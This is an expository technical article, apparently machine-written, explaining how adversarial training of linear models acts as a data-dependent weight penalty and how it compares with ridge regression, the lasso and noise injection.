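# Adversarial training as data-dependent regularisation, and what this implies for generalisation

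## What are adversarial training and regularisation, and what does it mean to say that one acts as the other?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to training data that has been deliberately altered to mislead it, so that small harmful changes to an input have little effect on its output. Regularisation is an older family of methods that keep a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) small or few, usually so that the model predicts better on new data. In a linear model, the two methods are nearly equivalent. One can work out the most harmful change to each input by hand, and substituting it into the training objective introduces a penalty on the size of the weights. Unusually, the strength of this penalty depends on the data and on how well the model already fits them.

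### Fitting a model to the worst case

A training example is a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The input $x_i$ is a list of $p$ numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or blood measurements, and the label $y_i$ is the number or class that the model should output. A loss measures how wrong one prediction is. When labels are numbers (regression), the usual loss is the squared difference between label and prediction. A linear model predicts $x_i^\top\beta = \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j$, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the residual $y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ is the prediction's error. Ordinary training picks the weights $\beta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

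A model with more weights than examples, $p > n$, is overparameterised. As long as no input is a weighted sum of the others, infinitely many choices of $\beta$ then fit every label exactly. They all have the same loss, so the choice between them has to depend on something else.

A model that fits its data well can still fail when its inputs change slightly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made a mistake more likely, and the error rate rose to 99%. Each pixel changes by a limited amount, but the classifier takes a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, so the small changes add up.

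Adversarial training puts such changes into the training problem itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum, a form that they trace back through robust optimisation to the statistician Abraham Wald. For a finite training set, a model with weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta} L(\theta,\, x_i+\Delta x_i,\, y_i).$$

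The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\Delta x_i$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training. The radius $\delta$ caps the size of each perturbation, and because the maximum sits inside the sum, each example gets its own perturbation, which can use the full radius. If the inner loss is small at the end of training, then no allowed perturbation of a training input can make the loss large, which is a stronger condition than resisting a particular list of attacks.

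In general, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution by projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the loss and returns it to the allowed region whenever it leaves. For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly.

"Size" depends on the choice of norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm every coordinate may move by up to $\delta$ at once. The $\ell_2$ norm caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and the $\ell_1$ norm caps the sum of the absolute changes. Each choice has a dual norm, which measures the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear output:

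$$\|\beta\|_* = \max_{\|x\|\le 1} \beta^\top x.$$

Suppose $\beta = (3,-4)$ and the perturbation has norm at most 1. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the perturbation that changes the output most is $(0.6,-0.8)$, which changes it by 5, the Euclidean length of $\beta$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, both coordinates can move by a full unit, so the largest change comes from $(1,-1)$ and equals 7, the sum of the absolute weights. With the $\ell_1$ norm, the largest change comes from moving only the coordinate with the larger absolute weight, $(0,-1)$, and equals 4. So $\ell_2$ is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. A radius of $\delta$ multiplies these changes by $\delta$.

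### Penalties set in advance

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) describes regularisation as keeping a flexible model and adding to its error function a penalty weighted by a constant $\lambda$. The model fits the noise in its training data if $\lambda$ is too small, and becomes too inflexible to fit the real pattern if $\lambda$ is too large.

Two penalties matter most here. Ridge regression minimises

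$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2,$$

and the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1.$$

People who train neural networks call the ridge penalty weight decay, because under gradient descent it shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. Ridge barely penalises a weight near zero, so it leaves many small weights in place. The lasso penalty is proportional to a weight's absolute value, so it pushes the weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, and this drives the less useful weights to exactly zero.

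In both formulas the penalty is a separate term that one could compute from $\beta$ and $\lambda$ alone, without the training data.

### What "generalisation" can mean

A claim that adversarial training "helps generalisation" might be about any of three quantities, and they do not have to move together.

Clean test error is the error on fresh, unperturbed inputs, and robust test error is the error on those inputs after the worst allowed perturbation. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) defines robust test error as the probability that the classifier mislabels some point within the allowed radius of a fresh input. Robust error can never be lower than clean error, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations.

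The remaining quantity is the gap between training and test error, which has a clean and a robust version. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses "generalization gap" for the clean version in its regression simulations. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) treats the robust version, the gap between adversarial loss on the training set and on the population, as related to ordinary overfitting. A small gap does not by itself show that a classifier performs well, since one that guesses at random is equally bad on training and test data and so has no gap.

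Li and Li construct an example in which these quantities differ. They start with a classifier that does well on clean inputs but fails under attack, and replace its output with the correct label inside a ball of radius $\delta$ around every training input. This reduces the robust training error to zero and leaves clean test error as low as before. The classifier is unchanged outside the balls, so it is still vulnerable on fresh inputs there, and robust test error stays high. They proved that a neural network can represent the modified classifier with a number of extra parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples times the input dimension, whereas a classifier that is robust on fresh inputs can need exponentially many parameters in the dimension.

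The patched classifier is a serious problem for any loose version of the regularisation view. The claim "adversarial training keeps the model simple, so it generalises" could be true of a model's clean error and false of the same model's robust error. Anyone citing evidence for or against the view therefore has to state which error it concerns.

### The claim

In a linear model, the inner maximisation of adversarial training can be replaced by a term in the weights, $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, which is added to each example's absolute residual before squaring. How strongly this term pulls the weights towards zero varies with the data, which is why the regularisation is called "data-dependent". Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that this differs from the usual regularisation set-up, where the loss and the penalty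 are separate terms. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, compare a kernel version with ridge regression, and there too the norm is inside the square, whereas ridge regression has it outside. Adversarial training therefore acts as regularisation in a loose sense. The two problems sometimes share a solution, but in general no choice of $\lambda$ makes them identical.

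Unfortunately that word has at least three meanings in this area.

One difference is that the adversarial penalty depends on the residuals, whereas a lasso penalty depends only on the weights. Under squared loss, the same perturbation raises the loss more on an example that the model already fits badly. Moving a residual from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the loss, while moving it from 3 to 4 adds 7. The same weights therefore incur a larger penalty when the fit is poor. In logistic regression, a linear model that outputs class probabilities, the penalty can nearly vanish. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that once the model classifies its examples with enough confidence, the loss flattens out and the adversarial term fades with it.

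The effect of adversarial training also depends on the geometry of the inputs. Suppose a model with one weight must output $+1$ and $-1$ at the inputs $+1$ and $-1$, which requires a weight of 1. If the inputs move to $\pm 0.1$, the model needs a weight of 10, so a penalty proportional to the weight's size is ten times larger at the same radius. Ridge regression and the lasso also respond to the scale of the inputs, but they lack adversarial training's sharp cut-off. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in the overparameterised case, the training data fix a threshold for the radius. At any positive radius up to that threshold, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Ridge regression only approaches its own minimum-norm interpolator as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

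The last meaning concerns where in input space the penalty acts, and it matters only for nonlinear models. A linear model responds to a given perturbation in the same way at every input, whereas a neural network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) changes from point to point. Multiplying together the largest stretching factors of the network's layers bounds the Jacobian at every input, so one can apply a global penalty to those factors. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, object that such a bound can be very loose. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat around each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes, so a global penalty mostly penalises steepness where there are no data, while a local penalty acts near the examples. By "data-dependent"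 they mean that the penalty acts locally in this way, not that it depends on the residuals.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest related result concerns random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs during training is equivalent, to second order in the size of the noise, to penalising the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the family that includes ridge regression. For a linear model those derivatives are the weights, so noise of variance $\eta^2$ in each coordinate gives exactly ridge regression with $\lambda=\eta^2$. The penalty does not depend on the residuals, because the noise has mean zero and its upward and downward effects on a residual cancel on average. A worst-case perturbation always pushes the residual away from zero, so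 there is no cancellation and the residual stays in the penalty.

Work on worst cases came from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under every error within stated bounds. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case error when the whole table of inputs and labels is uncertain, and read the result as Tikhonov regularisation. As the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives it, with a shared budget $\delta$ for the table the robust problem becomes

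$$\min_\beta\ \|y-X\beta\|_2+\delta\sqrt{\|\beta\|_2^2+1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, did the same for the lasso by giving each feature (each column of $X$) its own budget, and they used the robustness to explain why the lasso's solutions are sparse. That equivalence is now textbook material, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states it as a theorem.

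These results produce a fixed penalty, unlike adversarial training, because all examples share one perturbation budget. The worst perturbation gives each example a share of the budget in proportion to its residual, so the vector of changes to the residuals points in the same direction as the vector of residuals. The lengths of the two vectors therefore add, which gives a separate penalty term. Adversarial training caps the perturbation of each example separately at $\delta$. Each residual grows by the same amount, so the two vectors no longer point in the same direction and their lengths do not add. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out which combinations of loss and budget give an exact fixed penalty. With a separate cap on each example, the penalty is exact for the sum of absolute errors and for the largest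 error, but not for least squares. They also showed that where the equivalence fails, the robust problem and the penalised one may have no solution in common, at any penalty strength.

In the same year, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training in the modern sense for neural networks, called it an effective regulariser, and compared its linear version with the lasso penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues showed in 2023 that adversarially trained linear regression has the same solutions as robust least squares with a cap on each row of $X$, the case where Bertsimas and Copenhaver had found no exact fixed penalty. For classifiers in general, *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) proves that adversarial training is equivalent to a regularised problem, without assuming a linear model or using an approximation. The penalty in that problem applies to the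 shape of the classifier's decision regions rather than to a vector of weights.

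## How does a worst-case perturbation of a linear model become a penalty on its weights?

When an attack perturbs the input of a linear model, the output splits into two parts,

$$(x_i+\Delta x_i)^\top\beta = x_i^\top\beta+\Delta x_i^\top\beta,$$

and the attack affects only the second. The perturbation may have thousands of coordinates, but the loss depends on it through one number, the shift $\Delta x_i^\top\beta$. To solve the inner maximisation, one only needs to know which shifts are possible within the radius and which of them raises the loss most.

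### From the perturbation to the penalty

A perturbation of size at most $\delta$ shifts the output by at most $\delta\|\beta\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm, and some perturbation always reaches this bound. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, that perturbation is $\delta\beta/\|\beta\|_2$, which points along the weight vector. Under $\ell_\infty$, it moves every coordinate by $\delta$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Reversing the perturbation reverses the shift, and shrinking it gives every value in between, so the possible shifts are exactly the interval $[-\delta\|\beta\|_*, \delta\|\beta\|_*]$. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses the $\ell_2$ version of this fact to replace a search over a high-dimensional ball with a search over a single number between $-1$ and $1$.

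Write $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$ for the residual. A shift of $t$ turns it into $r_i - t$, whose square is largest when $t$ has the opposite sign to $r_i$ and the full size $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. If $r_i=0$, both directions are equally bad. Averaging over the training set gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\Delta x_i\|\le\delta}\bigl(y_i-(x_i+\Delta x_i)^\top\beta\bigr)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2.$$

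Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, state this for every $\ell_p$ norm from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$. They stress that the same $\delta$ appears on both sides, so there is no need to work out which penalty strength corresponds to which radius. The right-hand side is also convex in $\beta$, because each term is the square of a non-negative convex function. A standard solver can therefore find the minimum without constructing any adversarial examples.

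With the weights $\beta=(3,-4)$ again and $\delta=0.1$, the model predicts $3-4=-1$ for the input $(1,1)$. If the label is 1, the residual is 2 and the loss is 4. The worst $\ell_2$ perturbation, $(-0.06,\,0.08)$, lowers the prediction by 0.5 and raises the loss to $2.5^2=6.25$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of the same radius can move the input to $(0.9,\,1.1)$, which lowers the prediction by 0.7 and raises the loss to $2.7^2=7.29$. If the label were $-0.9$ instead, the residual would be only 0.1, but the $\ell_2$ attack would still shift the prediction by 0.5 and raise the loss from 0.01 to 0.36.

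### The cross term

Expanding the square separates the adversarial loss into three terms:

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\delta\|\beta\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The last term depends only on the weights and a constant, and under an $\ell_2$ attack it is the ridge penalty with $\lambda=\delta^2$. The middle term makes the penalty depend on the data, because it multiplies the norm of the weights by the mean absolute residual.

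In the $\ell_2$ example with a residual of 2, the loss rises by 2.25, of which the cross term contributes 2. With a residual of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.35, of which the cross term contributes only 0.1. The cross term is larger than the last term whenever the mean absolute residual exceeds half the shift $\delta\|\beta\|_*$. Because the cross term is proportional to $\delta$ and the last term to $\delta^2$, the cross term dominates at small radii unless the model fits the data almost perfectly.

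The cross term is the product of the size of the weights and the size of the residuals, so training can reduce it by shrinking either one. A ridge penalty, by contrast, depends only on the weights. The cross term therefore acts both as a penalty on the weights and as a second loss, on absolute instead of squared errors, which counts for more when the weights are large.

Both effects appear during training. Sabelli analysed stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one example at a time, for Gaussian inputs in high dimension. Up to constant factors, the risk under $\ell_2$ adversarial training evolves like the risk under ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. The ratio of the weight vector's length to the model's current error governs the process.

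The penalty would separate from the loss, as it does in the older results from robust optimisation, if the examples shared a budget and the perturbations only needed a root-mean-square size of at most $\delta$. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that the worst-case loss is then

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\delta\|\beta\|_*\Bigr)^2.$$

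This expands into the same three terms, except that the root-mean-square residual replaces the mean absolute one. The expression is therefore a perfect square, and minimising it is the same as minimising its root, which is the sum of the root-mean-square residual and a penalty on the weights. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, this root is the objective of the square-root lasso. With a separate cap on each example, the expression is a perfect square only if all the residuals have the same size.

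The two kinds of budget also lead to different attacks. Suppose the training set has two examples, with residuals 2 and 0.1, and the weights have length 5. With a cap of 0.1 on each perturbation, the worst-case loss is the average of 6.25 and 0.36, about 3.31. With a shared budget, the attack uses a perturbation of about 0.141 on the example with residual 2 and only 0.007 on the other, and the worst-case loss rises to about 3.67.

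### Random noise of the same size

Random noise adds a far weaker penalty than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. Suppose the noise is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction, and has mean squared length $\delta^2$. The $p$ coordinates share this between them, so each has variance $\delta^2/p$, and the expected loss on an example is

$$r_i^2+\frac{\delta^2}{p}\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

This is the ridge-type penalty that Bishop derived. It has no cross term, and for noise of a fixed length it weakens as the dimension rises. In the running example, $p=2$ and the noise adds 0.125 to the loss whether the residual is 2 or 0.1. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the noise penalty is 784 times smaller than the last term of the $\ell_2$ adversarial penalty, without counting the cross term. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular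 to the weight vector, so most of the noise's length has no effect on the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this point in 2014 and tested it on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples at $\delta=0.25$. Training with random changes of $+0.25$ or $-0.25$ to each pixel still left the error at 86.2%, and training with uniform noise over the same range gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. These figures are for a single-step attack, and the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues is stronger, so the 17.9% is weak evidence of how robust the network was. The poor results from training with noise are stronger evidence, because a stronger attack could only have increased those networks' error.

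The formula for noise is an average over infinitely many draws. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied a random feature model, which is linear in fixed random functions of the input. They found that training with Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to training with a weighted ridge penalty as the number of noise injections tends to infinity.

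### Other losses, and classification

Finding the range of possible shifts did not require the squared loss. Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a general theorem in 2023. For any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss $\mathcal L$ of the model's output (a finite convex function on the real line always meets the second condition),

$$\max_{\|\Delta x\|\le\delta}\mathcal L\bigl((x+\Delta x)^\top\beta\bigr)=\max_{s\in\{-1,1\}}\mathcal L\bigl(x^\top\beta+\delta s\|\beta\|_*\bigr).$$

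The output ranges over an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so only two values need comparing. In regression, if the loss $\ell$ is convex and increases with the absolute residual, the worst-case loss is $\ell(|r_i|+\delta\|\beta\|_*)$.

How much this adds to the ordinary loss depends on how steep the loss is. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, show that at small radii an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds

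$$\delta\|\beta\|_1\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\bigl|\mathcal L'(x_i^\top\beta,\,y_i)\bigr|,$$

up to terms that vanish faster than $\delta$, where $\mathcal L'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For squared loss the slope has size $2|r_i|$, which gives the cross term back. If the loss is the absolute error, its slope has size 1 almost everywhere and the penalty is a plain $\delta\|\beta\|_1$. This fits Bertsimas and Copenhaver's finding that the sum of absolute errors gives an exact fixed penalty.

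For a classifier with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the analogue of the residual is the margin $y_i x_i^\top\beta$, which is positive when the classification is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin as far as possible, and the attacked loss is

$$\ell\bigl(y_i x_i^\top\beta-\delta\|\beta\|_*\bigr).$$

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) interprets this geometrically. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the margin is $\|\beta\|_2 d$, where $d$ is the example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. The attack reduces the margin to $\|\beta\|_2(d - \delta)$. Adversarial training therefore moves every example a distance $\delta$ towards the wrong side, and correctly classified examples closer than $\delta$ to the boundary cross it. Weight decay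 leaves the examples where they are and changes only $\|\beta\|_2$, which sets how sharply the loss responds to distance.

### A penalty that can fade

Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. This loss is nearly a straight line with slope $-1$ when $m$ is very negative, and nearly flat when $m$ is large. An attack that lowers the margin by 0.5 therefore adds about 0.481 to the loss at a margin of $-3$, 0.161 at a margin of 1, and 0.0016 at a margin of 6. Squared loss has no flat region, so an attack adds $\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$ to the loss even on an example that the model fits exactly.

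Goodfellow and colleagues considered this fading the most important difference between $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and the lasso penalty, which they call $L^1$ weight decay. Adversarial training subtracts $\delta\|\beta\|_1$ from the margin inside the loss, whereas the lasso penalty is added to the loss and depends only on the weights, however well the model separates the classes. In that sense, they argue, weight decay is more pessimistic. It is more pessimistic still with more than two classes, because it treats every class's weights as if one perturbation could fully exploit them all at once, which is usually impossible. They expected weight decay to overestimate the damage from an attack even more in deep networks.

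In their experiment with maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well at $\delta=0.25$. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than $\delta$, and left the network stuck at over 5% training error. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but gave no regularisation benefit.

The hundredfold gap is less striking once we account for the slope of the loss, which multiplies $\delta$ but not $\lambda$. In logistic regression, the size of the slope is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. By Xie and Huo's formula, an untrained model that gives each label a probability of one half has, at $\delta=0.25$, a penalty like that of a lasso with coefficient 0.125. Once the average probability of the wrong label has fallen to 1%, the matching coefficient is 0.0025. This arithmetic is rough for a ten-class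 network and a radius that is not small, but it shows why one fixed coefficient cannot imitate adversarial training from start to finish.

Galloway and colleagues objected that the MNIST comparison gave a single result from one trial, on a network of unreported depth, and that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported no test of weight decay on the logistic regression model that motivated the argument. They also objected that the penalty fades only for confident *correct* predictions, which a linear model can achieve under attack only if the radius is small. When they trained logistic regression on the same task of telling 3s from 7s, at $\delta=0.25$, the loss stayed in its straight-line region for much of the training, so the penalty did not switch off.

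Whether the penalty can switch off depends on whether the classes remain separable under attack. If every training example keeps a positive margin after its worst perturbation, doubling all the weights doubles every attacked margin and lowers every loss. The objective then doesn't limit the size of the weights, and the optimiser determines which direction they take as they grow. But if the attack carries an example across the boundary, scaling up the weights increases that example's loss. With $\beta=(3,-4)$, a margin of 1 and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, doubling the weights reduces the attacked logistic loss from 0.474 to 0.313. At a radius of 0.3 the attacked margin is negative, and doubling the weights raises the loss from 0.974 to 1.313.

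Galloway and colleagues' adversarially trained model classified about 96% of clean test digits correctly, but only 71% under the attack it was trained against. Roughly three digits in ten therefore had a negative margin under attack, where the penalty is close to its full strength. The penalty can fade under logistic loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues described, but their own linear example does not meet the condition for this at the radius they chose.

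The same experiments show that weight decay can protect a linear model better than the maxout comparison suggests. Squared-norm weight decay, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, cut the error under attack at $\delta=0.25$ from 99% to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. A very strong $\ell_1$ penalty, with $\lambda=32$, cut the error under attack to 25%, slightly below the 29% that adversarial training reached. Galloway and colleagues attach little importance to scores at a single radius. An attack that completely changed about 20 well-chosen pixels reduced the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy.

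### Which weights an $\ell_\infty$ attack removes

An $\ell_\infty$ attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so one would expect it to concentrate the weights on few features, as the lasso does. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how this comes about during training. For a linear classifier, one step of gradient descent on an attacked example changes the weight $\beta_j$ in proportion to

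$$g_i\,\bigl(y_i x_{ij}-\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\bigr),$$

where $g_i$ is the size of the loss's slope at the attacked margin. The average of $y_i x_{ij}$ over the data measures how strongly feature $j$ goes with the label. If that strength is below $\delta$, the second part tends to win and the weight shrinks. Their theorem makes this precise for the average step, applied to a group of features that are independent of the others once the label is known. It describes the direction of training and does not say where the weights end up.

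The formula also suggests why a lasso penalty might behave differently. The lasso step would be $g_i\,y_i x_{ij}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$, where the slope $g_i$ is evaluated at the ordinary margin and multiplies only the data term. As the model grows confident, $g_i$ falls and the penalty becomes larger relative to the data term, so strong features lose weight along with weak ones. In adversarial training, $g_i$ multiplies both terms, so they shrink together and the threshold for a feature's strength stays near $\delta$.

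In a synthetic test by Chalasani and colleagues, eight identical features agreed with the label 70% of the time and eight others were coin flips. Ordinary logistic regression, trained on 700 examples, gave the useful features a total absolute weight of 0.724 and the random features 0.661. Adversarial training at $\delta=1$ reduced these totals to 0.205 and 0.001, with the same accuracy on clean data.

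But that radius is an odd choice. The features take the values $+1$ and $-1$, so an attack of radius 1 can move any of them to zero. The exact minimiser therefore sets every feature weight to zero, and the remaining 0.205 must be there because training had not reached that minimiser. The useful features have a strength of 0.4, while the coin flips typically have a strength of about 0.04 because of chance imbalances in the sample. A radius between those two values would be a fairer test of the threshold. Chalasani and colleagues did vary the radius, and the weights on the coin flips approached zero much sooner than the others.

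The experiments on real data used logistic regression models that predict whether someone who sees an advertisement will take an action the advertiser wants. Each record had around 100 features, mostly categorical, which expanded to about 400,000 columns. A weight counted as significant if it was at least 1% of the largest. In campaign 735, adversarial training at $\delta=0.01$ reduced the share of significant weights from 12.2% to 0.51%, while the area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random responder above a random non-responder) rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.765. The reduction was smaller in other campaigns. In campaign 479, the share fell only from 11.2% to 6.2%.

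They reported that an $\ell_1$ penalty did not match the effect in this setting. For campaign 735, the penalty reduced the share of significant weights to about 5% before the ranking began to get worse, and never reduced it below 2.5%. On the synthetic data, it removed the coin flips only when $\lambda$ was very large ($\lambda\ge200$). The two methods worked well together. Adversarial training left many weights tiny but not zero, and a light $\ell_1$ penalty then set them to exactly zero.

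These leftovers may come more from the optimiser than from the objective. Xie and Huo proved that the exact solution of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can contain true zeros. They kept the number of features fixed, let the number of examples $n$ grow, and shrank the radius in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If a feature's true weight is zero, its estimate then has a positive probability of being zero in the limit. Attacks with norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, including $\ell_2$, lack this property. Even with the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the probability of selecting exactly the right features does not approach 1. Xie and Huo fixed this with a two-step procedure that first fits the model without an attack, then uses the resulting weights to set a different radius for each feature.

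The claim that $\ell_1$ regularisation falls short has since narrowed. The advertising results come from a 2018 version of the work, and in the 2020 version Chalasani and colleagues report that an $\ell_1$ penalty does almost as well as adversarial training for logistic regression. They measured how sparse the models' *attributions* were, meaning the shares of a prediction that a standard method assigns to each input feature, on an index from 0 to 1. On a dataset of mushrooms both methods raised the index by 0.06, with nearly the same loss of accuracy. On a dataset of spam emails adversarial training raised the index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%, while the $\ell_1$ penalty raised the index by 0.15 and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. A clear gap remained only for neural networks. On MNIST adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and the $\ell_1$ penalty by 0.004, which led them to suggest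 that sparse attributions in a deep network need not come from sparse weights.

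## When does adversarial training give the same answer as ridge regression, the lasso or the minimum-norm solution?

With a single training example, the comparison takes only a few lines. Take an input $x$ of Euclidean length 1 with label 1, and an $\ell_2$ attack. Any part of the weight vector perpendicular to $x$ makes the vector longer without changing the prediction, so the best weights are a multiple of the input, $\beta=wx$, and the adversarial loss is

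$$\bigl(|1-w|+\delta|w|\bigr)^2.$$

For $w$ between 0 and 1, the sum inside the brackets equals $1-(1-\delta)w$. If $\delta<1$, this falls as $w$ rises, so the minimum is at $w=1$, where the model fits the label exactly. If $\delta=1$, every $w$ from 0 to 1 does equally well. If $\delta>1$, the minimum is at $w=0$. The solution therefore jumps from $w=1$ to $w=0$ as the radius $\delta$ passes 1.

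Ridge regression on the same example gives $w=1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.99 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.5 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.01 at $\lambda=100$. This weight changes continuously with $\lambda$ and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive $\lambda$. If $x$ lies along a coordinate axis, the lasso weight is $1-\lambda/2$, which falls linearly to zero at $\lambda=2$ and stays there for larger $\lambda$.

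With more examples, there are generally two thresholds instead of a single jump at $\delta=1$, and Ribeiro and colleagues found both in 2023. Adversarial training gives the minimum-norm interpolator when $\delta$ is at or below the lower threshold, and sets every weight to zero when $\delta$ is at or above the upper one. Between the thresholds, its solutions sometimes match those of the lasso or ridge regression.

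### Small radii: the minimum-norm interpolator

Suppose that the model is overparameterised and that no input is a weighted sum of the others. Let $\hat\beta$ be the interpolator with the smallest dual norm, which means the smallest $\ell_2$ norm for an $\ell_2$ attack and the smallest $\ell_1$ norm for an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The theorem states that $\hat\beta$ minimises the adversarial loss at a positive radius $\delta$ if and only if $\delta\le\bar\delta$, where

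$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha=\arg\max_{\|X^\top\alpha\|\le 1}\alpha^\top y.$$

The vector $\hat\alpha$ has one entry per training example and solves the dual of the minimum-norm problem. The dual's maximum value, $\hat\alpha^\top y$, equals $\|\hat\beta\|_*$. The $i$-th entry of $\hat\alpha$ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as the label $y_i$ changes. If an entry is large, a slightly worse fit to that example would allow much smaller weights.

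This makes it possible to derive the threshold by comparing a cost with a saving. At the interpolator every residual is zero, so each example's loss is $(\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*)^2$. Now let the model miss label $i$ by a small amount $t$. The norm of the weights can fall by $|\hat\alpha_i|t$, which lowers the term $\delta\|\beta\|_*$ by $\delta|\hat\alpha_i|t$ in all $n$ losses, while the residual adds $t$ to one of them. To first order, the total loss changes by

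$$2\delta\|\hat\beta\|_*\,t\,\bigl(1-n\delta|\hat\alpha_i|\bigr).$$

The miss pays only if $n\delta|\hat\alpha_i|>1$. If $\delta\le\bar\delta$, this is false for every example, and because the loss is convex, a point that no small change can improve is a global minimum. The published proof expresses the same balance in subgradients. At a residual of zero, the absolute value has a kink, where its slope can take any value $\rho_i$ between $-1$ and 1. The slopes that cancel the pull of the norm are $\rho_i=-n\delta\hat\alpha_i$, and they lie in the permitted range exactly when $\delta\le\bar\delta$. (If several vectors $\alpha$ attain the maximum, the one with the smallest largest entry sets the threshold.)

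Ridge regression has no such threshold because missing a label by $t$ adds only $t^2$ to the loss, while the penalty falls in proportion to $t$. A small enough miss therefore always lowers the total, however small $\lambda$ is. In adversarial training, the cross term from the previous section makes the loss rise in proportion to $t$ as well, so the rise can exceed the fall in the penalty.

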